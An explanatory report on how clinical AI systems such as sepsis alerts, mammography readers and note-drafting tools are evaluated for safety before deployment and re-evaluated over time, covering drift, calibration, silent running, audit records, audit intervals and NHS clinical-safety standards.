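# Safety evaluation of clinical AI before and after deployment, and when to repeat it

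## What safety evaluation of clinical AI is and why a pass can expire

Safety evaluation of clinical AI means finding out what harm the software could do to patients, how often it would do so, and whether its benefits justify that risk where it will be used. Clinical AI is software that uses a model trained on past data to inform or carry out part of a patient's care. Much of the evaluation happens before the software is first used with patients. Afterwards the patients and the clinic change, and often the software does too, so a result that held one year may not hold the next.

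### The systems and the people around them

Risk scores, image readers and note-drafting systems are all kinds of clinical AI, and they fail in different ways. A risk score turns entries in a patient's record into a probability or a points total. Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital record software, supplies one that scores inpatients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It alerts staff when the score crosses a threshold. Treatment may start late if the system misses a septic patient, and nurses may stop looking at the alerts if they come all day.

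An image reader rates scans for signs of disease. ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara does this for mammograms. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Transpara has approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets European Union rules.

Canvas Medical's Hyperscribe, one of the newest group of systems, uses language models to turn audio of a consultation into structured chart entries. A draft can omit an allergy or list a drug the patient never took, and there is no single correct text to compare it with. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, a paper from the company, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) instead had twenty clinicians write 1,646 sets of grading criteria across 823 cases.

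Companies make many of these systems, and regulators authorise the ones that count as medical devices. Hospitals, health systems and screening programmes buy them, and clinicians have varying freedom in how they use them. In a German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 119 radiologists at 12 sites chose whether to switch the image reader on. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) called regulation "inconsistent and undeveloped" in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. Its gaps leave some of the oversight to buyers. The University of Michigan's hospital, for example, has a committee that can take a clinical AI system out of use.

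### One framework, four occasions

A combined framework is one set of hazards, measures and limits for evaluating a system both before deployment and during use. A hospital might list missed sepsis as a hazard, use the share of septic patients who trigger an alert as the measure, and set 70% as the minimum acceptable share. It then keeps all three fixed so that it can compare results from year to year.

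Safety evaluation takes place on four occasions: before deployment, on scheduled audit dates, after an update to the system such as a retrained model or a new threshold, and after a change in the clinic such as a new scanner, a merger or a different treatment protocol. Before deployment, the hospital may run the system on live patient data without showing clinicians the output (silent running). The accepted results of this first evaluation, together with the software version and test conditions, become the baseline for later comparison. Later evaluations may repeat all or part of the first. A trigger is an event, date or measured signal that obliges someone to re-evaluate.

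### Sensitivity, discrimination and calibration

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the system does not flag. If 20 of 200 inpatients have sepsis and an alert fires for 15 of them, its sensitivity is 75%. If it also fires for 27 of the 180 patients without sepsis, its specificity is 153 out of 180, or 85%. Staff then see 42 alerts, of which 15 are correct. These figures apply at one alert threshold. A lower threshold would catch more sepsis and raise more false alarms.

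Discrimination depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients by risk. Suppose a model assigns risks of 60% and 30% to two patients who have sepsis, and 40%, 20% and 10% to three who don't. In five of the six possible pairings of a septic patient with a non-septic one, the septic patient has the higher predicted risk. The model's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is therefore five sixths, or about 0.83. Random ranking would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

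Calibration is how closely predicted risks match what happens. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 10% risk, about 10 should turn out to have the condition; if 20 do, the true risk is twice the stated one. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) explains two summary figures. The calibration intercept should be 0, and a negative value means predictions are too high overall. The calibration slope should be 1, and a lower value means predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones.

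A model can rank patients well and still misstate their risk. If all five risks in the ranking example were halved, the order would stay the same and the AUROC would still be 0.83. But an alert that fires at 20% would catch only one of the two septic patients instead of both, because the other's risk would drop from 30% to 15%. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example using ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant and has an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would not change the AUROC, but even a woman who almost certainly had cancer would fall below the usual 10% threshold for advanced surgery.

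Milder versions of this error occur in practice. The 2019 paper compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, which researchers had tested on two million patients. The NICE Framingham model overestimated risk, but a buyer who compared only how well the models ranked patients would have chosen it, because its AUROC was slightly higher than QRISK2's (0.776 versus 0.771). At the usual 20% threshold, Framingham selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the well-calibrated QRISK2 selected 110.

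Even good ranking and good calibration together do not establish that a model helps anyone. For that, the 2024 paper recommends a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, which counts true positives and subtracts false positives at a price that the threshold fixes:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ patients) − (false positives ÷ patients) × (threshold ÷ (1 − threshold))

A 10% threshold means that clinicians will accept nine false positives for one true positive, so each false positive subtracts one ninth of the value of a true positive. For the ward of 200, with the alert set at 10%, the net benefit is 15/200 − 27/200 × 1/9 = 0.06, equivalent to six correct alerts per 100 patients with no false ones. Alerting on every patient would give a net benefit of zero.

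### How a pass expires when nobody touches the model

A risk score or image-reading model that nobody retrains gives the same output for the same input year after year. But the test it passed measured how it performed on the patients of the time, with the machines used to examine them, at one threshold, and when used by a particular staff.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's mammography reader by a team that includes Google researchers. The team set the software's threshold on British screening data from 2016 and ran it silently at 12 London sites in 2023. It ranked the old and new mammograms equally well, with an AUROC of 0.98 on both, but the threshold was too low for the London sites. The software would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3%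 at the other for further tests, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would have missed this. After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The London phase included only 73 cancers, so it is weak evidence on detection, but the recall rates are based on more than 9,000 cases.

A model's performance can also decline gradually. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness to temporal dataset shift in clinical medicine* tested a sepsis model built on intensive-care records from 2008–2010. On admissions from 2017–2019, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms per 100 patients.

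### Kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives, in how those data relate to outcomes, or in the system's performance. Distinguishing its causes is useful because a hospital learns about each from different people and fixes each in a different way.

The patients may change, for instance when an urban hospital acquires rural practices. Differences between hospitals suggest how much this can matter. In their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues cite a model of rheumatoid arthritis outcomes whose AUROC was 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital. It is hard to predict which moves will hurt a model's performance. In the letter itself, they warn that models from academic centres may fail in community hospitals, yet *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts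 for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* found that models transferred well from academic to community hospitals but poorly in the other direction.

A disease may become rarer or more common. Suppose sepsis falls from 10% to 5% of inpatients while the alert keeps its sensitivity of 75% and specificity of 85%. Among 400 patients, it now catches 15 of 20 cases and fires wrongly for 57 of the other 380, so the share of alerts that are correct drops from 36% to 21%. Predicted risks also tend to become less accurate, but the change in frequency alone does not determine whether they will be too high or too low. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a coronary disease model from centres where 31% of patients had the disease. Its predictions were too high in Innsbruck (calibration intercept −1.04), even though 44% of patients there had the disease, which would lead one to expect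 predictions that were too low.

Clinical practice and record-keeping can change even when the disease does not. Statins lowered the rate of heart disease among people with a given set of risk factors, so older cardiovascular models began to overpredict it. Coding changes are more abrupt. When American insurers and hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international disease codes, one in six diagnostic categories rose or fell in frequency by more than 20%, according to a study of 18 million adults that Finlayson and colleagues cite. They also report that a model of intensive-care deaths failed when the hospital replaced its data-management software, because the new program recorded identical measurements slightly differently. Changes in how clinicians order tests can also affect predictions. For up to 86% of laboratory tests, the time of the order was more useful to a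 predictive model than the result. If a hospital adds such a test to its routine admission bundle, its patients' risk scores may rise even though the patients are no sicker.

New equipment can change the measurements before they reach the record. In the mammography study, the software recalled 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those whose images came from an older Hologic machine. Some upgrades are harmless. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin assay, a blood test for heart damage, and the researchers' detector found no shift. It did find one at another hospital, where only the number of BNP and D-dimer tests doctors ordered had changed.

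Lastly, staff may respond differently to the output as they get used to it. Radiologists who rely on computer marks may search the rest of the image less carefully, a habit known as automation bias. Early studies suggested that an older generation of mammography software helped radiologists, but some later analyses found that they did worse with it. Testing the software alone cannot detect this change in behavior, since the output has not changed.

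A surge in alerts can have more than one cause. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused Epic's sepsis alerts because nurses reported too many of them. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chairs the hospital's AI committee, attribute the alerts to drift, because fever no longer indicated bacterial sepsis as it once had. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found the same surge elsewhere, with the share of inpatients who triggered an alert rising from 9% to 21% within weeks. They also note that hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The study did not check whether the alerts were correct, so its counts show that the burden on staff grew but not whether the model got worse.

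### From staged evaluation to three views on timing

Staged evaluation of medical software dates from the 1970s. In 1975 Edward Shortliffe and Randall Davis set out a process that *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (Morley, Morton and colleagues, 2021) lists as eight stages: define the goals, develop with frequent re-evaluation, test performance formally, test acceptability and efficacy in a realistic setting, observe the service there for an extended period, study its usefulness on a large scale, make final changes, and release it with plans for maintenance and updating. Shortliffe had worked on MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections, and a later book chapter on it, *The Problem of Evaluation*, calls evaluation a "continual" process. But seven of the eight stages come before release, and the last covers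 maintenance and updating without requiring another test. Morley and colleagues added a monitoring phase to three earlier ones. *Clinical evaluation of AI for health* (2023), by a joint group of the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, says evaluation should continue "for as long as the product continues to be used", and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) makes a similar argument for AI in general. Practice has been slower to change. A review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

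There are three views on when to test again. The first is that hospitals and makers should re-evaluate at set intervals and after every known change, even if nothing looks wrong. The second, which Dolin and colleagues defend, is that they should monitor the system continuously and re-evaluate when a statistical test indicates a change in the data or in performance. The third is that the maker and the regulator should agree in advance which changes the maker may introduce and which tests each must pass, as in the FDA's predetermined change control plans. Most authors combine the three but differ on which to rely on most.

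## What is tested before deployment and what record it leaves

Before deciding whether to deploy a clinical AI system, a hospital states what the system is for, lists how it could cause harm, tests it on past records, runs it silently on live data and lets a few clinicians use it. Each step can expose faults that the earlier ones miss. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) set out a procedure for much of this work in *The medical algorithmic audit*, which they adapted from a general method for auditing AI by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues. The procedure has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Their main example is a system for detecting hip fractures on X-rays.

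### Intended use and the hazard list

In the scoping stage, the auditor writes down the system's intended use (which patients, which condition, who reads the output and where) and its intended impact on care. The hip system was meant to detect fractures near the top of the thigh bone, and a positive result would lead to admission under the orthopaedic team. The intended impact included faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. This step needs no patient data, yet it can show that a hospital plans to use a product outside the purpose its maker tested it for. The auditor also names any outcome so severe that it should never happen, as hospitals already do for surgery on the wrong limb.

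Mapping turns these statements into a list of hazards. Liu and colleagues use failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method in which people draw a process step by step and work out how each step could fail. For each failure, they look for a cause earlier in the process and a consequence later. With a sepsis alert, for example, laboratory results might reach the record late, so the model scores the patient on yesterday's values, the alert fires hours late, and the patient waits for antibiotics.

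The auditor then ranks the hazards. In the hip audit, severity ran from 1 (minor, with no injury) to 4 (catastrophic, with possible injury or death), and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). Auditors usually multiply the two scores to get a "risk priority number". A late sepsis alert with severity 4 and frequency 2 would score 8, and a duplicate alert with severity 1 and frequency 4 would score 4, so the hospital would look into late alerts first. Liu and colleagues warn against treating any particular number as safe. The numbers only rank hazards, and they can be compared with those from a later audit only if both audits use the same scales.

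### Errors in past records

A hazard list contains only the hazards its writers thought of. Past cases with known outcomes show which failures happen and how often, and a hospital learns most from its own cases. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for an early version of its sepsis model. Outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUROC of 0.63, according to *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model missed 67% of septic patients while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

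During artifact collection, the auditor gathers what the test needs: labelled cases, a description of how staff collected them, the model's version and any earlier evaluations. Developers rarely share their code, but Liu and colleagues think a hospital can learn nearly as much by running the model on new cases and studying its output.

The testing stage starts with a review of the system's errors. The hip system's summary figures looked excellent. The University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022) reports that it found 95.5% of fractures, against 94.5% for the best radiologist, and correctly cleared 99.5% of unbroken hips, against 97% for the doctors. The auditor, radiologist Lauren Oakden-Rayner, then examined the wrong answers one at a time. The system had missed one fracture so obvious that probably no doctor would have missed it. Several other errors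 involved bones deformed by Paget's disease or other conditions. To find out whether this was a pattern, the audit team labelled every hip in the data that had abnormal bones or joints. The error rate among these hips was 50%, compared with 2.5% overall.

Once a pattern is clear, the auditor looks for its cause in the input data, in the way people use the system, or in the model itself. A hospital can often fix problems with the data or the way the system is used, but only the maker can retrain the model. Liu and colleagues describe a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 in images that showed a chest drain and 0.77 in images without one. A drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model had probably learned to recognise the treatment. This is serious because the model works worst on patients who have not yet been treated.

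Subgroup tests check for such gaps systematically. Some subgroups, such as age and sex, are already in the data, but a clinician must first label the images for others, such as the presence of a drain. The hazard ranking helps the auditor decide which of these are worth labeling. Stress tests deliberately change the input. One group of researchers found that the position of the patient's shoulders and the "left" and "right" markers on the film could cause errors in a COVID-19 model for chest X-rays.

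Later work tries to find weak subgroups with less guesswork. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses algorithms to group similar images without labels, then checks whether the model does worse on any group. The researchers found meaningful weak groups in both artificial and real data. But an auditor who checks fifty subgroups will find some that look bad by chance, and may miss a real problem in a small subgroup. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) therefore recommends that audits report their statistical power and correct for the number of comparisons. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) aims to reduce the amount of labelling an audit needs. It picks the next cases to check where the model seems weakest, and the auditor can stop at any point without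 raising the risk of a false alarm. The researchers tried it on a language-model system that analyses clinical notes, looking for weak subgroups that make up at least 5% of cases.

### Information that exists when the alert is needed

A model can pass all these tests and still be of little use in patient care. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a lactate test, and the order raises the patient's risk score. The order was already in the record when the model made its prediction, so the model could legitimately use it. But the doctor learns nothing new from the alert, and the same model may do much worse on patients nobody is worried about.

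Yang and colleagues propose a check for this. The hospital first decides at what point in care it wants the prediction. It then traces where each important input comes from and checks whether that input would exist at that point. Next, it chooses an observable sign that staff have begun to suspect the condition, such as the first order for a blood culture, and measures performance only on predictions made before that sign appears. Since nobody can observe the moment a doctor first becomes concerned, the hospital repeats the analysis with other plausible signs.

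They analysed no new data, but they cite earlier studies that show what such a check can find. The early Epic model had an AUROC of 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When researchers also removed predictions made after the first evidence that staff were planning treatment, the AUROC fell to 0.47, no better than chance. Under a similar restriction, the AUROC of an updated version barely changed, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. The two studies used different methods, so their figures can't be used to compare the versions directly, but they show that the problem is worth testing for and that not every model has it.

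If a maker claims that its system recognises deterioration before clinicians do, Yang and colleagues ask for three more tests. In the first, reviewers read the record as it stood at successive times, without knowing what happened next, and judge when the deterioration became recognisable. The second measures how well the model's output matches those judgments, and the third compares the time of the alert with the first sign of clinical suspicion. Suppose reviewers see no deterioration in the 06:00 record but recognise it in the 10:00 record, and the first sign of suspicion is a doctor's order for a blood culture at 14:00. An alert at 12:00 counts as recognition two hours before the order. An alert at 05:00 is a prediction of something not yet visible, and one at 08:00 is ambiguous because the deterioration became recognisable at an unknown time between the two reviews. The expert time required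 is unknown, but is probably more than many hospitals could provide.

### Safe decisions on the way to a diagnosis

Systems built on language models can advise on tests, treatment and discharge over several days, so a score for the final diagnosis leaves out most of their advice. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) developed ClinTraj, an audit that rates every decision along the way.

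The researchers used 300 cases: 96 cardiology admissions to a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 to an American one, and 108 published teaching cases from several specialties. They replayed each case in stages. At each stage, the AI system saw only the evidence available by then, with the doctors' opinions removed, and had to recommend what to do. An AI judge rated each decision for clinical validity and, on a scale from 0 to 3, for potential harm. Because such judges can be unreliable, people with clinical backgrounds also rated 300 complete runs, with three raters per run, and senior physicians settled large disagreements. The main results are based on these human ratings.

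Seven systems were tested on the Chinese cases. Among runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, an estimated 55.2% included at least one earlier decision with moderate or severe potential harm (95% interval 43% to 67%). The figure was 76.2% for the American admissions and 39.6% for the teaching cases, though only four systems were tested on those. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs on the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of those successful runs included a potentially unsafe decision. The most common failure was leaving out something urgent. The share of risky decisions rose from 23% at admission to 29% at the last stage before discharge.

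No patient received the advice being rated. In a pilot, ten of the raters assessed the same 50 errors, and their agreement on whether each was moderately or severely harmful was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The exact percentages therefore depend heavily on who does the rating. The finding that a good final diagnosis can hide poor advice is more reliable, because it appeared in all three sets of cases.

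### Silent running

Tests on past records use data that someone has already extracted and cleaned. Silent running uses live data from the hospital's computers, with its late results, missing values and unexpected file formats. It is also the last chance to measure the model before its output starts to affect how clinicians treat patients.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto that reads ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys and predicts which ones have an obstruction that needs surgery. On held-out past images, its AUROC was 0.90. When the team ran it silently on 523 kidneys from August to December 2020, its AUROC was 0.50, and at the chosen threshold it flagged every kidney as obstructed.

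The main cause of the failure was the file format. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85. The new patients were also younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, but these differences did not explain the failure, because adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. After the model was retrained, its AUROC was 0.91 in a second silent run on 711 kidneys.

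The team also checked subgroups in that second run and reported sensitivity above 90% in all of them, which they took as support for the model's safety. Sensitivity for girls was 100%, but there were only six obstructed kidneys in that group, and detecting all six is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 55%. A hospital that stored only the percentage could not tell at the next audit whether a drop to 80% reflected a real decline or chance.

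Silent running can also be done badly. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies published from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer described checking the output against the actual conditions of patients at the site.

### Limited live use and the decision to deploy

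Limited live use shows what clinicians do with the system's output, which silent running cannot. A ward or a small group of staff sees the output, and the hospital checks whether they notice mistakes and whether the system slows them down. Most hospitals count on clinicians to catch bad advice, but clinicians can fail to do so at this stage. Chen and colleagues cite a study of a language-model system in African primary care in which 67 of 115 actively harmful recommendations ended up in the final clinical notes.

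Their own work suggests that catching an error may not be enough when a system advises over several days. They took 150 runs in which a system had made its first serious error and compared different kinds of feedback. Telling the system only that its decision was rejected fixed the error 24.8% of the time. Explaining the problem, the right action and the reason fixed it 73.6% of the time. But the system made a new, unrelated unsafe decision within the next two stages after 30.2% of the explained corrections, compared with 19.7% of the bare rejections. A pilot should therefore track both whether staff correct errors and what the system does afterwards.

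Feedback from users is useful but skewed. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software that runs imaging models inside hospitals. At the Montreal Heart Institute, clinicians rated 14.9% of the reports over 13 weeks, and 78.1% of the ratings were positive. The team notes that clinicians look more often at cases the system has flagged, so approval does not measure accuracy. The negative ratings may be more informative, since in 41 of the 140 clinicians reported a missed finding that mattered clinically.

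The audit's reflection stage brings the results together for a decision. A hospital can deploy the system as it is, require extra human checks, restrict its use or reject it. The maker can retrain the model, move the threshold or narrow the intended use. For the hip system, Liu and colleagues suggest further monitoring of patients with deformed bones and, if the problem is confirmed, excluding them from its use. They note that some patients may then get a worse service than others. They also recommend considering a hard stop, which is a minimum level of performance, agreed in advance, below which the hospital removes the system at once.

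A hospital may need to decide more than once whether to use a system. The Coalition for Health AI's *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024) has separate checkpoints before a pilot and before full deployment, and a third that the hospital repeats for as long as it uses the system. At each checkpoint, someone gathers the evidence and someone else judges it. This is sensible because people who have spent months installing a system may not be the best judges of whether to abandon it.

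### How much evidence comes with a product

Few products are deployed with evidence from all these steps. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for clinical trials of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They linked 34 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials, although their table classes four of those trials as retrospective. Twelve devices had results on the trial registry. Only three (0.2%) had a trial whose main outcome was a direct effect on patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function.

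The trials were often small, with 25 of the 34 enrolling 500 people or fewer. Nine reported any subgroup analysis, and three reported results by race or ethnicity. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials. An earlier review, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, covered 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and found similar results. It identified six randomised trials and a bias assessment for 8.7% of devices.

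The count of 34 is probably too low, because Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials through links in FDA summaries, could not open some of those links, and left out unregistered and unpublished studies. Not every device needs a trial that measures deaths. An accuracy study may be enough for software that outlines an organ on a scan, because a doctor can see a mistake. An accuracy study is weak evidence for a sepsis alert, which helps only if staff respond to it and treat patients sooner. A hospital that buys such a product will often have to produce the most relevant evidence itself.

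### The baseline record

Somebody else can repeat the evaluation only if the hospital records enough detail. PACS-AI's "model facts label" is a working example of such a record. It lists a model's intended use, eligible patients, performance overall and by subgroup, calibration, known failure modes and the date of the last revalidation. PACS-AI will not show a model's output to clinicians until the model has a label and has passed silent running.

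The team has already found mistakes by applying these rules to its collection of models. One label named the wrong type of scan, several trained models were missing, and the heart-ultrasound software lacked files it needed to install properly. None of the affected models had reached clinicians. The label's subgroup results also matter, because a model can perform much worse in some patients than it does overall. DeepRV, which estimates how well the right side of the heart is pumping, had an AUROC of 0.80 in internal tests but 0.55 among patients whose heart attack began in the right coronary artery.

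Version numbers need to cover the software that runs a model as well as the model itself. Kadoury and colleagues found that the same model gave different results with different releases of PyTorch, the software library that ran it. They now send ten benchmark scans with each model so that every hospital can confirm it gets the expected answers. Published studies often omit even the model's version. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found it in only 35 of 131 studies of eye-imaging products.

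The PACS-AI team's description of its label omits some necessary entries, including what staff should do if the system is off and who may switch it off. Staff need instructions for working without the system because its sudden withdrawal can cause harm if nobody remembers the old procedure. The table shows a fuller record for an invented hospital whose sepsis alert scores 1,000 patients a month, of whom 60 have sepsis.

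| Item | Entry for the sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| Versions | Model 2.1, with the releases of the record system and software libraries it runs on |
| Data sources | Vital signs and laboratory results from all adult wards; doctors confirm sepsis by reviewing charts |
| Threshold | Alert at a predicted risk of 10% or more |
| Overall result | Sensitivity of 80% (576 of 720 septic patients over 12 months) |
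| Subgroup results | Sensitivity by age, sex, ethnicity and ward, with the number of septic patients in each |
| Acceptable limit | Sensitivity of at least 70% |
| Fallback | Nurses screen for sepsis using the vital-signs chart |
| Authority to switch off | A named senior doctor, with a named deputy for nights and weekends |

At baseline, the alert catches 48 of the 60 septic patients each month and misses 12. At the 70% floor it would catch 42 and miss 18, so the hospital accepts up to six more missed patients a month before it must act. A real hospital would also set a limit on false alarms. The baseline covers a full year because one month has too few cases. With 60 patients, the 95% interval around a measured 80% would run from about 68% to 88%, so the true rate could have been below the floor from the start. With 720 patients, the interval is about 77% to 83%.

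## The case for repeating the evaluation at set intervals and after known changes

A hospital with a baseline record still has to decide when to repeat the evaluation. One policy is to do so at set intervals and in response to known changes. Scheduled audits can catch a decline that nobody has noticed. Tests prompted by a change can catch a fault before it harms many patients, especially if the hospital runs them before the change takes effect.

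### Audits by date

A model can pass a test on outside data and still work badly in a particular clinic. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) explain in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that patients and measurement procedures differ from place to place and change over time. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue for repeated local testing in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. They object to treating one or two tests on other hospitals' data as general proof of safety. Researchers often choose such data because they are available, and many models depend on how a hospital delivers care as well as on biology. They question how a model that predicts readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

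Under their proposal, each hospital tests the model on its own patients before deployment, first on past records and then in silent running, and repeats the test for as long as it uses the model. They borrow the routine from machine learning operations, the engineering discipline of running models at scale. Their two-page letter contains no new data and no recommended interval. They suggest fine-tuning the model on the cases from the silent run, but they don't discuss the fact that this creates a new version, which the hospital needs fresh cases to test fairly. They also expect local validation to measure clinical usefulness, so a repeat evaluation has to include some observation of live use as well as silent running.

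The Royal College of Radiologists (2026) gives British imaging departments a monitoring procedure in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*. It compares the procedure to the MOT, the yearly roadworthiness test for British cars. The College wants departments to audit devices periodically against a reference standard and also to monitor operational figures routinely, so that checks do not depend on the calendar alone. It sets no default interval, and each department chooses the frequency, sample size and limits for action according to clinical risk and workload.

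The first step is to keep an inventory of software, because a department without one may not notice that a version has changed. Since October 2024, regulations have required British providers to list the software that helps them interpret images made with ionising radiation, including the current version and the year they installed it. The College suggests listing other imaging AI as well.

The College's worked example is software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The department audits it first in silent running, then in live use and periodically after that. In the simple audit, staff collect every X-ray that the software flagged and check whether the flag was right and whether emergency doctors had already spotted the problem. In the fuller audit, they search all the radiology reports for collapsed lungs and review each disagreement between report and software. If disagreements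 rose from 3% to 8% over two audits, for instance, the department might review the affected cases and watch the software more closely until it found the cause.

Both forms of the audit can miss the most dangerous errors. The simple audit covers only flagged X-rays, so it can't find a collapsed lung that the software overlooked. The fuller audit finds overlooked cases that a radiologist reported, but it counts a case as a correct negative if the radiologist missed it too. A department worried about missed disease also needs an independent review of some X-rays that neither the software nor the radiologist flagged.

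The College notes that staff may not need to establish the truth in every case if they only want to detect change and use the same method each time. That is reasonable as long as the radiologists' error rate stays the same. If radiologists begin to defer to the software, they will disagree with it less often while the number of missed cases rises.

### How long the interval should be

The invented hospital from the baseline record has 60 patients with sepsis a month, and its alert catches 80% of them. A longer interval gives the auditor more cases and a more precise result, but it also lets a fault last longer. The 95% margin around a measured sensitivity is approximately:

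margin = 1.96 × √(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ number of septic patients)

Suppose sensitivity falls to the 70% floor, so that the alert misses six more septic patients a month. If the fall is equally likely to happen on any day, the next audit will come, on average, half an interval later.

| Audit interval | Septic patients in the audit | 95% margin around 80% | Average delay | Extra missed patients |
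|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 60 | 10 points | 0.5 months | 3 |
| Quarterly | 180 | 6 points | 1.5 months | 9 |
| Yearly | 720 | 3 points | 6 months | 36 |

These delays leave out label lag, the time between an alert and finding out whether it was right. If doctors take a month to confirm from the charts who had sepsis, the alert misses six more patients in every row.

The delays also depend on the first audit after the fall detecting it. When the hospital compares one quarter with its baseline year, a difference has to exceed about 6.5 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If sensitivity was 70% throughout the quarter, the audit would detect the fall about four times in five. A monthly audit would detect it less than half the time. If the fall came halfway through the quarter, the audit would include weeks from before it, so the measured sensitivity would be about 75%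 and the alert would pass the audit about two times in three. If it passed, the next audit would come four and a half months after the fall, and by then the alert would have missed 27 extra patients. Breaking down each audit by month makes a sudden drop easier to see.

The hospital's 70% floor is a poor trigger on its own, because when the true sensitivity is exactly 70%, the measured figure will be below the floor only about half the time. A second, higher limit that prompts an investigation would help.

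For this hospital, a quarterly audit is a sensible compromise. A hospital with ten septic patients a month would need 18 months to collect the same 180 cases.

Small subgroups take far longer. Suppose one ethnic group makes up 5% of the septic patients, or three a month. A year's audit would include 36 of them, giving a margin of 13 points. Collecting 180 would take five years and collecting 720 would take twenty, by which time the hospital would probably have replaced the model. Twenty hospitals of the same size could collect 180 in one quarter if they pooled their results. The Royal College of Radiologists regards large analyses of bias as normally the manufacturer's job, and recommends that departments contribute to them through national or multicentre projects. But pooling can hide a local fault. If one hospital's laboratory feed breaks, the average across all twenty may barely change.

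### Tests after a known change

England's National Health Service (NHS) already treats a change to software as a reason to reconsider its safety. The NHS standard DCB0129 covers companies that make health IT systems, and DCB0160 covers organisations that use them. The manufacturer writes a safety case report describing the system's risks and their controls. According to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, a hospital has the right to request that report, and must then assess the risks in its own setting.

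The NHS's *Guidance on Clinical Safety requirements* applies DCB0160 to any "new or modified" system. Local policies also cover changes to systems. Birmingham and Solihull Mental Health NHS Foundation Trust's *Clinical Safety of Health IT Systems Policy* (2023), for example, covers modification and decommissioning as well as deployment. In a 2024 letter about electronic patient records, quoted in Digital Health News' *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review*, the patient safety minister Gillian Merron also included version upgrades.

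The current versions of both standards date from 2018. NHS England acknowledges in its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* that they do not adequately address the risks of AI. Its focus groups in 2025 also asked for stronger requirements on monitoring after deployment. A public consultation on both standards closed in September 2026. Health bodies must currently "have regard to" the standards, which is a weaker duty than complying with them. New legal powers allow a revised version to bind health bodies and their IT suppliers more firmly.

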